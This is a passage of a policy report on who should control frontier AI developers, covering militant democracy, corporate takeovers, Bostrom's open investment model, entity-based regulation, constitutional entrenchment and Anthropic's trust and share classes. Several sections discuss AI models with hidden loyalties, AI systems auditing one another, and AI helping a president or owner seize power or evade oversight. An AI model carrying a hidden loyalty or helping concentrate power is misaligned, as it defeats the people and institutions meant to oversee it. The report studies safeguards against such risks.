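Anthoula Malkopoulou and Ludvig Norman object to militant democracy even if officials never use its power to exclude parties. Their article *Three Models of Democratic Self-Defence* (2018), reprinted in Malkopoulou and Kirshner's *Militant Democracy and Its Critics* (2019), relies on an idea of freedom as non-domination. A person is dominated if someone else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their life, even if that never happens. A constitution that lets officials exclude parties puts every party in this position. Malkopoulou and Norman add that the doctrine reflects a distrust of ordinary citizens, since it expects judges and political leaders to rescue democracy and leaves everyone else as spectators.

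They also question the usual lesson from Weimar. Historians increasingly stress that the Nazis' rise depended on democratic procedures and also on widespread intimidation and political violence, much of which ordinary criminal law already prohibited. To that extent, the republic's collapse supports enforcing conduct rules firmly more than it supports banning parties that obey the law.

But Malkopoulou and Norman think Kelsen's alternative is too thin, because formal rights are of little use to people without the time or money to exercise them. They draw on Heller and on the Danish lawyer Alf Ross, who, after the Nazi occupation of his country, examined what a democracy needs to survive. They propose reducing inequality, providing education and social security, and involving more people in politics, so that fewer have a reason to support an extremist party.

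The militant democrat can answer that such reforms take years and a dangerous party may be months from power. Defenders of bans cite speed as one of the main advantages of a ban. Malkopoulou and Norman concede that no method is fail-safe. They also doubt a popular argument on their own side, that taking part in elections makes extremists more moderate. It may do so, but it may also give them money, a platform and respectability.

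Social reform would do even less about Larkfield's investor, who needs 51% of the shares but no popular support. Kelsen's argument gives the investor little help, because it rests on the equality of citizens, each with one vote, whereas an investor can buy more votes. Democratic theory therefore gives strong reasons against barring someone from running for president but very weak ones against barring someone from buying a company.

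### Takeovers as a check on managers

The standard argument for letting anyone buy a company comes from the American legal scholar Henry Manne, who described a "market for corporate control" in a 1965 article. If managers run a company badly, its shares sell for less than they would be worth under better managers. An outsider can then buy a majority of the shares cheaply, replace the managers and profit when the price recovers. Managers who want to keep their jobs have to keep the share price up, even if no one makes a bid. This protects small shareholders, who have neither the time nor the votes to supervise managers.

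Suppose Larkfield's managers waste so much money that its shares sell for $60, although they would be worth $100 under competent management. An investor who buys control at $75 a share and installs competent managers gains $25 a share, and the sellers gain $15. If the law bars the only two investors with enough money to bid, the current managers can keep wasting the company's money. An exclusion rule protects current managers, good or bad. It may also remove the best-informed bidders. Manne thought that a company's competitors were often in the best position to see that it was badly run, and competitors are among the first buyers a legislature might want to exclude.

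The evidence suggests that this discipline is real, though its size is uncertain. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), studied American companies after their states passed laws that made takeovers harder. Wages rose, especially for white-collar workers. Companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profitability fell. The legal scholars Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan later argued that such laws made little difference, because boards already had other ways to block a hostile bid.

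Manne's argument depends on the share price, which measures what a company is worth to its shareholders. The price does not reflect harm to outsiders unless the company expects to pay for it, which is a serious gap for a frontier AI developer. Suppose Larkfield is well run, but its safety committee delays releases and so lowers the value of its shares from $100 to $90. A buyer who intends to keep the committee could pay up to $90 a share, but one who intends to abolish it could pay up to $100 and would win the auction. Takeovers would then penalize managers for being careful and give control to the buyer most willing to put other people at risk.

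A conduct rule can correct this. If the law requires the same testing from every owner, a buyer gains nothing by planning to skip it, and the careless bidder loses the extra $10. Making the company pay for the harm it causes would have a similar effect for moderate harms, but not for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it has and its shareholders lose only what they invested. Manne's argument for open access is therefore fairly good if strict safety rules are already in force, and poor otherwise.

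The threat of a hostile takeover also disciplines managers at fewer developers than one might expect. Nobody can take over Anthropic against the wishes of its founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes, and small groups of shareholders control Alphabet and Meta. Barring some buyers from these companies would barely weaken this discipline, because their managers already face little threat of a hostile bid.

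Political theorists have reached a similar view of competition between parties. *Battle, competition, and game* argues that someone can see democracy as a competition and still support active measures to protect it. It describes a German tradition that saw protecting democracy as a form of market regulation. A competition authority, for instance, can punish a cartel without deciding which companies deserve to succeed.

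### Bostrom's Open Global Investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest case for open ownership of AI developers. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) argues that investors all over the world should be able to buy shares in the companies that build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. Governments would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them, and the companies would adopt stronger internal governance than usual, with more frequent board meetings and more resources for oversight.

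Bostrom wants the politicians, business leaders and governments who could wreck an AGI project to have a stake in its success. A Chinese fund with shares in an American developer would profit if that developer succeeded, so China would have slightly less reason to race against it or sabotage it. American investors would have a reason to oppose nationalisation. The model also uses property rights and company law, which courts already understand, and would be much quicker to set up than a new international body. Bostrom thinks the present system already resembles it.

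Much of the paper concerns expropriation, meaning a government's seizure of the company or its profits. Officials could pledge not to nationalise the developer, and treaties could repeat the pledge. The company could also place data centres in several countries. In one technical version, each country in a group would hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. Stopping the company would then require a large enough group of countries to withhold their messages.

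Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than a project owned by the US government. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. World share ownership has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have a coefficient of about 0.96, because it would leave out 95.8% of the world's people.

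The comparison is less helpful for judging control. A coefficient measures how widely shares are held, but whoever assembles a majority of the votes decides what the company does. In Bostrom's example, class A shares carry one vote, class B shares ten and class C shares a thousand. If one founder held 1% of the shares, all of them class C, and everyone else held class A, the founder would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom gives the numbers only as an illustration and would prefer votes to be spread widely too.

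The model is also less open than its name suggests, and even the leading advocate of open investment does not want to leave the most powerful shares entirely to the market. Anyone could buy class A shares, but the company might reserve the more powerful classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and might cap any one country's holdings at about 20%. In this report's terms, the restriction on share classes is an eligibility rule, since a country can qualify by accepting the framework, while the cap is a general limit that applies to every country equally.

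The pledges against expropriation would limit the government's options if Larkfield's investor turned out to be dangerous. It would have promised not to take the company away or force foreign shareholders to sell. It could still ban a product or halt development until the company met safety standards, so the model depends heavily on conduct rules. But Bostrom doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up if AI capabilities rose very quickly. In that case, he writes, the outcome would depend increasingly on the values and competence of the individuals in key positions.

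This admission is awkward for the open-access view, because if the individuals matter that much, there is an obvious reason to check who they are. Bostrom proposes instead to bring the government closer to the company, through regular meetings with a task force, officials who work inside the company, or a board that monitors it continuously. That would give more people a chance to object to a bad decision, but it would help only if the officials were trustworthy. If they were loyal to a president who wanted the models for personal use, having them inside the company would make the models easier to get.

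### Regulating the developer

Most laws and bills on AI apply either to models with certain properties or to particular uses of AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) instead proposes regulating the large companies that build the most advanced systems. Its sample text covers any person or organisation that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

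They chose spending because the usual measure, the computing power used to train a model, is becoming less reliable. A vetoed California bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that line but outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics, partly by using more computing power on each answer. A company's budget changes more slowly than its methods and is easier for officials to measure.

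Some dangers also have little to do with the properties of any one model. A foreign government might steal a secret algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a developer that secretly abolishes an internal body meant to guard against such risks. Larkfield's investor did something similar, but openly. A rule about the company could prevent this where a rule about models would not.

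At a minimum, the rules would require a developer to disclose its riskiest activities and any dangerous new capabilities. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences, constant inspections and security clearances for staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose among these options and say they may disagree about the details.

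If such a law had covered Larkfield, the investor would have taken on every duty when it acquired the shares. Deleting the safety committee from the charter would have achieved little if a statute required the company to have one. If the company also had to report changes in governance, regulators would have known about the plan to abolish the committee. Both rules would have applied to the founders as well, so the state would not have needed to predict whether the founders or the investor was more dangerous.

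None of the duties that Ball and Ramakrishnan list includes a test of owners, although they take banking as one of their models and bank regulators judge who may own a bank. Their proposal is compatible with such a test. They do borrow from banking the practice of treating businesses under common control as one, to deal with companies that split themselves up to avoid the spending threshold. Their scheme would miss developers that stay below the threshold, and they admit that it would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller companies.

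Legislators have mostly taken the same approach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale: the risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The act combines the revenue of companies under common control, but it does not require a developer's buyer to get a regulator's approval. Two of the federal proposals of 2026, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill, also regulate conduct, and Anthropic's draft uses similar thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. These thresholds measure harm, so they do not change when a company is sold.

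### When the holder can change the rules

The main weakness of a conduct rule is that it stops working once the person it restrains can repeal it. Putting important rules in statutes largely solves this problem for private owners such as Larkfield's investor. It does not solve it for a president who can replace the people who enforce those statutes, or for an owner allied with the president.

The US Voting Rights Act of 1965 shows how long a strong conduct rule can last and how it can fail. The act required states and counties with a history of racial discrimination to get federal approval before changing their election rules. In a chapter of Malkopoulou and Kirshner's volume, Kirshner praises the act because it blocked discriminatory measures without taking political rights from the people who proposed them. The requirement worked for almost half a century, until 2013, when the Supreme Court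 struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval. Congress has not replaced the formula.

Defenders of open access can reply that exclusion rules are no safer from political interference than rules on conduct. A president who can dismiss the members of an AI testing commission can probably also dismiss the officials who screen buyers of AI companies, and replace them with people who will approve an ally. A friendly Congress can repeal a ban on certain owners as easily as a testing requirement. I-CONnect's *From Militant Democracy to Militant Constitutionalism* makes the related point that courts and other legal safeguards are politically fragile unless citizens organise to defend them.

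The reply is right about repeal, but an exclusion rule has to survive only until officials turn a dangerous person away. If they succeed, the person who most wants to repeal the rule never gains the power to do it. A conduct rule has to survive for as long as such a person holds control, and that person will often be trying to weaken it.

That advantage depends on officials recognising the person in time, which they could not do with an opportunist who formed a plan only after the purchase. By then the exclusion rule could no longer keep the opportunist out, but the testing statute would still apply to the next model if the commission was still willing to enforce it.

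## The case for protecting the rules instead of vetting the people

Screening can miss a dangerous person, and conduct rules can fail once someone who dislikes them is in charge. Supporters of a different approach assume that both safeguards will fail and that a bad person will eventually gain control, by purchase or by election. They try to make sure the country survives that person's time in charge.

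In *Liberty by Design*, the software engineer Jordan Fisher (2025) tells Americans to assume that they will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and to build a government in which democracy would survive even that. This assumption avoids the weakest step in the case for exclusion, which is proving what a buyer or a candidate intends. It also covers the opportunist who forms a plan only after taking over. But protection then depends entirely on the constraints. Lawmakers can strengthen them by dividing authority, so that no holder can remove a constraint alone, or by entrenching the constraints, so that removing them takes longer or requires more people to agree.

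### Dividing power

In Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), Stanford political economist Andy Hall draws three principles from the history of constitutions and applies them to AI companies. The oldest is that power must be divided. The Greek historian Polybius thought the Roman republic was stable because the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies each defended their own power and could check any of the others that sought more.

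Hall also argues that constraints must be self-enforcing, meaning that powerful people must have their own reasons to obey them. His example is the English settlement of 1688, as described by Douglass North and Barry Weingast. Before then, the Crown often changed or broke the terms of its loans, so lenders were wary and credit was expensive. Afterwards, major changes to taxes or loan terms needed Parliament's consent. In return, Parliament agreed to fund the state. It could also credibly threaten to remove a monarch who broke the bargain, so both sides were better off keeping it.

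Finally, institutions must outlast the people who run them. Frederick the Great of Prussia believed in religious tolerance and a free press, but nothing bound his successors to his views. Hall asks what would happen to Anthropic's values after a public listing, a hostile takeover or a change of leader.

The English bargain held because the Crown needed money that Parliament could refuse. The owner of an AI developer similarly depends on chips, electricity, investors and customers, and a president depends on Congress for funds. But if AI systems did the work of a ruler's supporters, as Forethought fears, the ruler would need other people much less, and constraints based on that need would weaken when they mattered most.

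Parliament relied on exclusion as well as rules. The Bill of Rights of 1689 barred Catholics, and anyone married to a Catholic, from the throne, on the ground that a Catholic ruler endangered the kingdom. Hall does not discuss this exclusion. The bar on Catholic monarchs is still in force, although few people would now defend the original reason for it.

Hall thinks the documents AI companies call constitutions fail all three tests. Anthropic's constitution tells its Claude models to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document, and can rewrite it whenever it likes. In *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticizes the major developers because their staff draft these documents in private and enforce them without third-party oversight.

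As a modest first step, Hall suggests that Anthropic set up an outside board of five to seven people whose only task is to prevent an AI dictatorship. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety evaluations and internal deliberations. The board could delay any release by 90 days while independent experts reviewed it, and a petition from employees could trigger the same delay. If Larkfield had signed such a contract, the investor could not have cancelled it by amending the charter, but could still have broken it and paid damages, or waited out the 90 days.

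### Spreading decisions and access

Dividing power inside an AI project means deciding who may use which capability. Forethought would decide this by how much harm each capability could do in the wrong hands. Strategic advice should usually go to many people, including representatives of every political party, because a group that had it alone could outmanoeuvre everyone else. Hacking ability should go first to the people who secure critical systems. Employees and auditors should have the best tools for AI research, since a hidden loyalty is easiest to build when nobody else knows how to find one. Military capabilities should not be widely shared, but several government bodies should oversee them.

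Forethought also proposes that armed forces buy AI from several developers, and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Contracts between developers and governments could give each side a veto over especially dangerous projects. If a country merged its developers into one national project, its legislature might have to approve the appointment and removal of the project's leaders.

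Giving more people access to a dangerous capability increases the risk that someone will leak or misuse it. A single project might also protect its models better from theft and face less pressure to race. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept these points but still think the risk of a coup weighs against centralising. They add that a safeguard is more likely to last if it barely slows researchers down, because a leader who wants to abolish it will struggle to find an excuse.

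*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending oversight beyond developers and governments. Because no organisation controls the whole chain from computing power to finished application, several partly independent centres would watch one another, each with its own means of applying pressure. Legislatures can attach conditions to the budgets of agencies that use AI. Pension funds can vote their shares or withhold their money, and hospitals and banks can refuse to buy from a developer that will not name the person who can stop a release.

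Rosenbacke and colleagues would give each developer an in-house supervisor who could halt certain steps, such as starting a training run above a stated size. The developers would pay the supervisors through a common fund, so that no developer could cut off its own supervisor's funding. They give no credit for a halting power that nobody has used or tested. Swiss regulators had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but they never used the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

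A developer can publish the names of its decision-makers without anyone's permission, but an outside supervisor needs at least a contract to have the power to halt work. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract is least binding when the stakes are highest, because a developer facing an expensive halt could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They therefore expect durable oversight to need legislation. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, which gives them an interest in the proposal.

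*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a similar system of mutual checks, but counts some AI systems as a fourth power alongside the people, the state and companies. It limits the proposal to liberal democracies with market economies, because such checks depend on a government that can distribute power.

Adding centres of power helps only if they want different things and know what is going on. Investors who profit from a release are unlikely to oppose it. When Larkfield's investor secretly promised the president sole access to the company's models, the pension funds and the hospitals were still independent of both men, but they had no reason to act until the agreement leaked, because they did not know about it. A rule that forces developers to disclose who uses their models may therefore do more to divide power than another committee would.

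### A president with better machines

The American law professor Alan Rozenshtein doubts that the existing division of power will hold. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, describes five ways in which AI can strengthen a president within current constitutional doctrine:

- A constant threat of AI-enabled attacks could justify emergency powers more or less permanently. The United States already has more than 40 continuing national emergencies.
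- Automated surveillance could let officials enforce every law against everyone. Congress set many harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor offences.
- The government could flood the public with personalised messages, since the constitutional protection of free speech does not restrict what the government itself says.
- Military decisions could escape oversight because secrecy hides them from Congress and nobody can fully explain how the AI system reached them.
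- A system trained on the president's speeches and orders could check every memo in the executive branch against the president's wishes.

The last of these does the most damage to divided power. Presidents have never fully controlled the nearly three million people who work for them. Civil servants delay orders, misread them or never hear of them, and some quietly resist. Rozenshtein suggests that this friction may be part of what protects the country from tyranny, though supporters of strong presidential control regard it as a defect. No statute requires it, so a president could automate it away without breaking any law.

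Rozenshtein's argument is less convincing where the check is a court order or a budget rather than a shortage of staff. He acknowledges that the Supreme Court has sometimes refused to defer in an emergency, as in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills. Congress could also refuse to pay for the systems. But new checks would be hard to add. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could require its approval before the executive deploys powerful AI, and could let emergencies lapse after 30 or 60 days unless renewed. A president could veto both measures, and Rozenshtein finds it very hard to imagine enough votes to override the veto.

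Fisher would give Congress and the courts access to AI as capable as the executive's, and give Congress as much computing power as the executive has. Congress's AI would read everything that went into and came out of the executive's AI agents. If it found something unconstitutional, Congress could quickly stop paying for the executive's computing power. Fisher thinks speed matters because a month's delay could allow as much damage as years would today. AI systems from several developers would also audit one another, so a hidden loyalty would have to go undetected by all of them.

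Fisher illustrates this with a story set in 2030. A president orders the FBI's AI system to build a case against political opponents, and the system refuses because the order is illegal. The president tries again, calling a former rival a terrorist. The system accepts, but Congress's AI detects that the target is a political opponent and alerts a committee of senators. The president then tries to bring in a more obedient system, but a million citizens pool their computing power and find a hidden flaw in it.

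The story is an illustration, and its happy ending depends on laws that Congress passed before this president took office and on a Congress that wants to catch the president. If the president's allies held both houses, they could ignore the alerts, cut the committee's budget and repeal the laws. Dividing power among institutions gives little protection when one party runs them all, which is the main reason to make some rules harder to repeal.

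### Why Congress cannot lock a statute

An ordinary American statute cannot bind a later Congress, and if two statutes conflict, the later one prevails. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, explain this principle and its history before arguing against it. Ohio once passed a law that "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the seat of Mahoning County. The legislature later voted to move the seat, and in 1879 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the earlier law could not stop it.

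The usual explanation is that a statute no later majority could repeal would in effect be constitutional law. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes the legal scholars John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, who argue that the Constitution allows such restraints only through Article V, the procedure for amending it. Otherwise, 51% of one Congress could do what the Constitution reserves for a much larger majority.

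Posner and Vermeule think the principle that one legislature may not bind its successors has no good justification. Nothing in the Constitution's text forbids Congress to entrench a statute. Defenders appeal to the equal authority of every Congress, but a rule that lets each Congress bind the next also treats them equally. They compare entrenchment with sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date. These clauses are widely accepted, although they also limit a later Congress, which can no longer keep the law by doing nothing. Posner and Vermeule find the appeal to tradition self-defeating because it lets past legislatures bind the present one, which the principle forbids.

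A rule that requires a supermajority to repeal a law is weak if an ordinary majority can repeal the rule itself. For example, if a statute bans bicycles from parks and says that only a two-thirds vote can repeal the ban, a later majority could repeal the two-thirds clause by an ordinary vote, and then the ban. The clause can prevent this by requiring a two-thirds vote for any change to the ban or to the clause itself. Delaware's company law already protects supermajority clauses in company charters this way.

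Evasion is harder to prevent. Posner and Vermeule imagine a legislature that leaves the ban in place but redefines "bicycle", or orders the park police to concentrate on litter. A later Congress could evade a limit on AI the same way, by redefining "model" or telling the testing commission to concentrate on toys. Posner and Vermeule reply that courts already have to detect evasion of every other kind of law. But they take no position on whether courts should enforce an entrenched statute against a later Congress. Without the courts, the statute would depend on the good faith of the legislators it was meant to restrain.

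The principle still holds despite their proposal, so a lasting limit on AI in the United States has to rest on something other than an ordinary statute.

### How constitutions lock their rules

Germany's Basic Law has one of the strongest protections against amendment. Most amendments need two-thirds of the votes in both houses, but Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that would affect the division of the country into states, their part in making federal law, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The drafters had good reason not to trust a supermajority alone, because the Enabling Act of 1933 had passed with one.

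Even this protection may be avoidable by replacing the whole constitution. Dixon and Landau point out in *Tiered Constitutional Design* (2018) that an unamendable clause leaves it unclear whether a country may do this. Article 146 of the Basic Law provides for a successor constitution if the German people freely adopt one.

India's Supreme Court created a similar limit that the constitution did not spell out. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), it held by seven votes to six that Parliament may amend any part of the constitution but may not destroy its "basic structure". Parliament later added words denying any limit on its power to amend, and the court struck those words down. Dixon and Landau see the doctrine partly as a response to an amendment procedure that had proved too easy. Most amendments needed the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and one party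 dominated Parliament for decades.

Other courts may be less bold. When Hungary's ruling party took away some of the Constitutional Court's powers, the court declined in 2011 to strike down the amendment, partly because the constitution contained no unamendable clause. Dixon and Landau conclude that drafters should write limits on amendment down in advance rather than count on judges to invent them.

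How hard an amendment procedure is to complete also depends on who holds the seats. In Colombia, Congress has to approve an amendment in two separate sessions. That was fairly difficult in the fragmented politics of the early 1990s, but it became easy under President Álvaro Uribe, who was popular and had a large coalition. Uribe won an amendment that let him serve a second term, and in 2010 the Constitutional Court stopped an attempt to allow a third.

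Sweden's parliament must pass the same constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, although a simple majority is enough each time. The Netherlands has a similar rule, which is why the Dutch amendment of April 1937 needed a further vote. Larkfield's investor had to win a majority only once, whereas under the Swedish rule the winner must face the voters again after they have seen what the majority was wanted for.

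A constitution would be unworkable if none of it could be changed. But if all of it is easy to change, politicians may expect the other side to undo constitutional compromises, and so be less willing to negotiate them. Balkinization (2022) discusses this danger. Dixon and Landau therefore recommend tiers, with most provisions fairly easy to amend and a few that protect democracy itself much harder. The US Constitution does this to a small extent, since no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

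The wording of the top tier involves a trade-off between precision and breadth. A precise rule, such as a one-term limit for presidents, is easy for citizens to recognise and defend, but a determined majority can often get round it. For example, a government that wanted to silence its critics could leave the right to free speech untouched and take over the body that regulates the media. A broad standard such as "the separation of powers" can catch the combined effect of many small changes, but it relies on judges who are independent enough to apply it. Dixon and Landau would use both kinds of wording, and they hope only to slow a determined majority down.

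Treaties also give foreign governments a say in the rules. Under international law, a state cannot use its own statutes to justify breaking a treaty. But within the United States a later statute overrides an earlier treaty, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a vote in Congress, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A president might therefore find it easier to leave an AI treaty than to get a statute repealed. The treaty's main strength would be that other countries would notice a withdrawal and respond to it.

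These locks work only if people have a reason to respect them. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson, 2011) examines how constitutional arrangements can become entrenched against opposition. Hall's principle of self-enforcement applies here too, since Article 79(3) would do little for a country whose judges, officials and voters had all stopped caring about it.

### One limit under three locks

These constitutional scholars weren't writing about AI developers, but one example shows how their locks would work. Suppose Congress bars frontier AI developers from giving a public official access to a model unless an independent inspector can read a log of everything the official does with it. This access rule would have outlawed the agreement between Larkfield's investor and the president. Now suppose a later president wants to get rid of the rule.

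| Where the rule stands | Who must agree to remove it | Shortest realistic time |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary statute | The House, the Senate and the president | Days |
| A statute that needs two votes with an election between | The House, the Senate and the president; then the voters; then the new House, the new Senate and the president again | A few months |
| The Constitution | Two-thirds of each house of Congress and 38 of the 50 states | A few months, and usually much longer |

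An ordinary statute requires agreement among the House, the Senate and the president, but they may act as one if the same party controls all three. The Senate's cloture rule can help the minority, since ending debate on most bills has required 60 of 100 votes. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) notes that this is only one of several kinds of legislative rule that can stop a majority from doing what it wants. But the Senate makes its own rules, and a determined majority has found ways to change how they work.

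The two-vote rule requires seven acts of consent. Six come from the same three institutions. The important addition is the seventh, which comes from the voters, whom the president's party does not control. The president's allies could still try to rush the voters by holding the first vote in October, just before an election, and the second in January. Sweden guards against this by normally requiring nine months between an amendment's introduction and the election.

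This lock has a more basic problem in the United States, because if Congress wrote the two-vote rule into a statute, a later Congress could repeal the rule itself in a single vote. The rule would hold only if Posner and Vermeule's view prevailed or if the Constitution provided for it.

If the access rule were in the Constitution, removing it by the usual route would require approval from 40 bodies: the two houses of Congress and the legislatures of 38 states. Thirteen states could block the change, and the president would have no formal role. A party that controlled the whole federal government would still have to persuade state politicians in most of the country. But adding the rule to the Constitution would require the same level of approval. Rozenshtein considers new amendments unrealistic in such a polarised country, and the last one dates from 1992.

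A state constitution is easier to change. In California, a petition with signatures equal to 8% of the votes in the last election for governor can put an amendment on the ballot, and a majority of voters can then adopt it. California could use this process to bind the developers based there, and its legislature could not remove the rule alone. However, Congress could override the rule with an ordinary federal statute, so the number of necessary actors would again be three.

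These figures all concern repeal. Even if entrenchment prevented repeal, a president could tell officials not to enforce the access rule, and might also be able to dismiss the inspector. That would take the agreement of very few people. Congress could make the rule harder to ignore by letting state attorneys general, or the developer's own employees, sue over violations.

### Locking in mistakes

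Entrenchment protects bad rules as firmly as good ones. The original US Constitution protected a great evil by stopping Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Article V forbade any amendment to that clause until the same year, and the clause stayed in place.

Technical rules can go wrong much faster. The threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 1047 was already a poor guide to capability when the bill was vetoed. If that figure had been in the federal Constitution, 38 states would have had to agree on a replacement, which by then would probably have been out of date too. Entrenching rules also raises an objection of principle. Van den Bergh wanted to protect democracy because it lets people correct their mistakes, but they may be unable to correct a mistake in an entrenched rule.

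One reply is to give the rule an expiry date. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose this for AI agents, whose instructions would lapse unless a named owner renewed them. It works less well for a law that restrains powerful people, because the law's supporters would have to act to keep it, whereas normally its opponents would have to act to repeal it. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. If the access rule had an expiry date, a president could end it without the House and the Senate by vetoing the renewal bill, unless two-thirds of both houses overrode the veto.

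A review clause avoids this problem. It obliges a legislature or an expert body to reconsider the rule on fixed dates, and the rule stays in force until someone changes it. However, the legislature may read the review and do nothing, so an outdated rule can survive many reviews. A sunset date therefore suits a technical threshold, which is likely to become outdated, and a review clause suits the access rule, whose lapse would help someone escape scrutiny.

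The most promising reply is to entrench procedures and leave standards open. A constitution could require an independent body to test the most capable models, publish the results and revise its definition of "most capable" every year. The body could then replace computing power with spending, or with a new measure, without amending the entrenched text. *Justification by constitution and tiered constitutional design?* (2024) supports a narrow top tier of entrenched rules like these. It argues that citizens can reasonably disagree about most constitutional questions, but much less about the minimum that democracy needs. The power to investigate developers and stop their work has a fair claim to be part of that minimum, but a specific number of computing operations does not.

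Whoever sets an open standard can abuse it. A body that wanted to please the president could define "most capable" so narrowly that no model qualified, and the entrenched duty to test would remain but apply to nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar point about their own proposals, noting that rules shift discretion to the people who define and measure the trigger rather than removing it.

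Lawmakers could reduce this risk by making the standard easier to tighten than to loosen. For example, the body could be allowed to add a model to its list at once, but required to wait six months and publish its reasons before removing one. The delay would hinder a president who wanted fewer tests, but the power to add models at once would give a hostile body a quick way to burden a rival's company. Dividing the appointments among the president, both parties in Congress and the states would make either abuse less likely. The rules would still depend on the people in those seats, so even a system designed to withstand bad people controlling AI development needs some way to choose good people to oversee it.

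## The case for leaving control with chosen stewards

Some AI developers have chosen in advance who will control them, and have tried to make sure that nobody can buy those people out. These stewards hold control because someone selected them to pursue a mission, however little of the company they own. The rules on who can be a steward are private eligibility rules, because a company rather than a legislature sets them.

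Leaving control with chosen stewards reverses the burden of proof. A government that wants to exclude Larkfield's investor has to show that the investor is dangerous, which is very hard to do before the purchase. A company with stewards doesn't have to show that any buyer is dangerous, because it excludes them all. It also leaves everyone's political rights intact, so most of the objections to militant democracy don't apply. It does have to defend its choice of stewards.

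### Why control should not be for sale

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published when the company set up its trust in 2023, gives the fullest version of the argument. Company law makes directors answer to stockholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue them. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves by bargaining over price. But someone harmed by an AI model may never have dealt with its developer, and so never had the chance to bargain. Economists call such harms externalities. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be exceptionally large, and thought that laws and social norms had not caught up with them.

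Public benefit corporation status lets directors consider these costs, but it gives the public no power over a director who ignores them. Anthropic created the trust to add another source of pressure on directors. It expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary business and focus on extreme cases, for example by making sure that executives had a reason to test a model for catastrophic risks before trying to release it ahead of a rival.

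Leaving control with chosen stewards also avoids a weakness in the market for corporate control, where the careless bidder for Larkfield could afford to outbid the careful one. If control is not for sale, a bidder cannot gain influence over safety by offering more money.

In its prospectus, Anthropic also calls its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This claim supports control only by those seven people, and only until they leave, whereas the argument from externalities would support any competent steward with no financial stake.

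### Anthropic's special shares

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and completed the listing on 19 November. It sold about 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), sets out five classes of stock. Most of the control lies in Class T and Class F, each a single share with no claim on profits.

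The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven founders, holds the Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors, and issuing more stock does not dilute it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four founders can decide how to vote it.

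Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each. Class N shares have the same claim on profits but almost no votes, and belong mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters.

Suppose one buyer acquired every Class A share and the founders stayed in the LLC.

| Decision | Who makes it | What the buyer could do |
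|---|---|---|
| Electing four directors | The trust | Nothing |
| Electing the other three | Class A and Class F, voting together | Cast 49.9% of the votes, and lose to any four founders who agree |
| Amending the charter | The board proposes, then stockholders vote | Cast 49.9% of the votes, and block a change that harms the special rights of Class A |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board | Nothing directly |
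| Paying dividends | The board | Collect whatever the company pays on Class A |

At the offering price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so the buyer could spend hundreds of billions of dollars and still not fill any of the seven board seats. Larkfield's investor needed only 51% of the shares to replace Larkfield's entire board.

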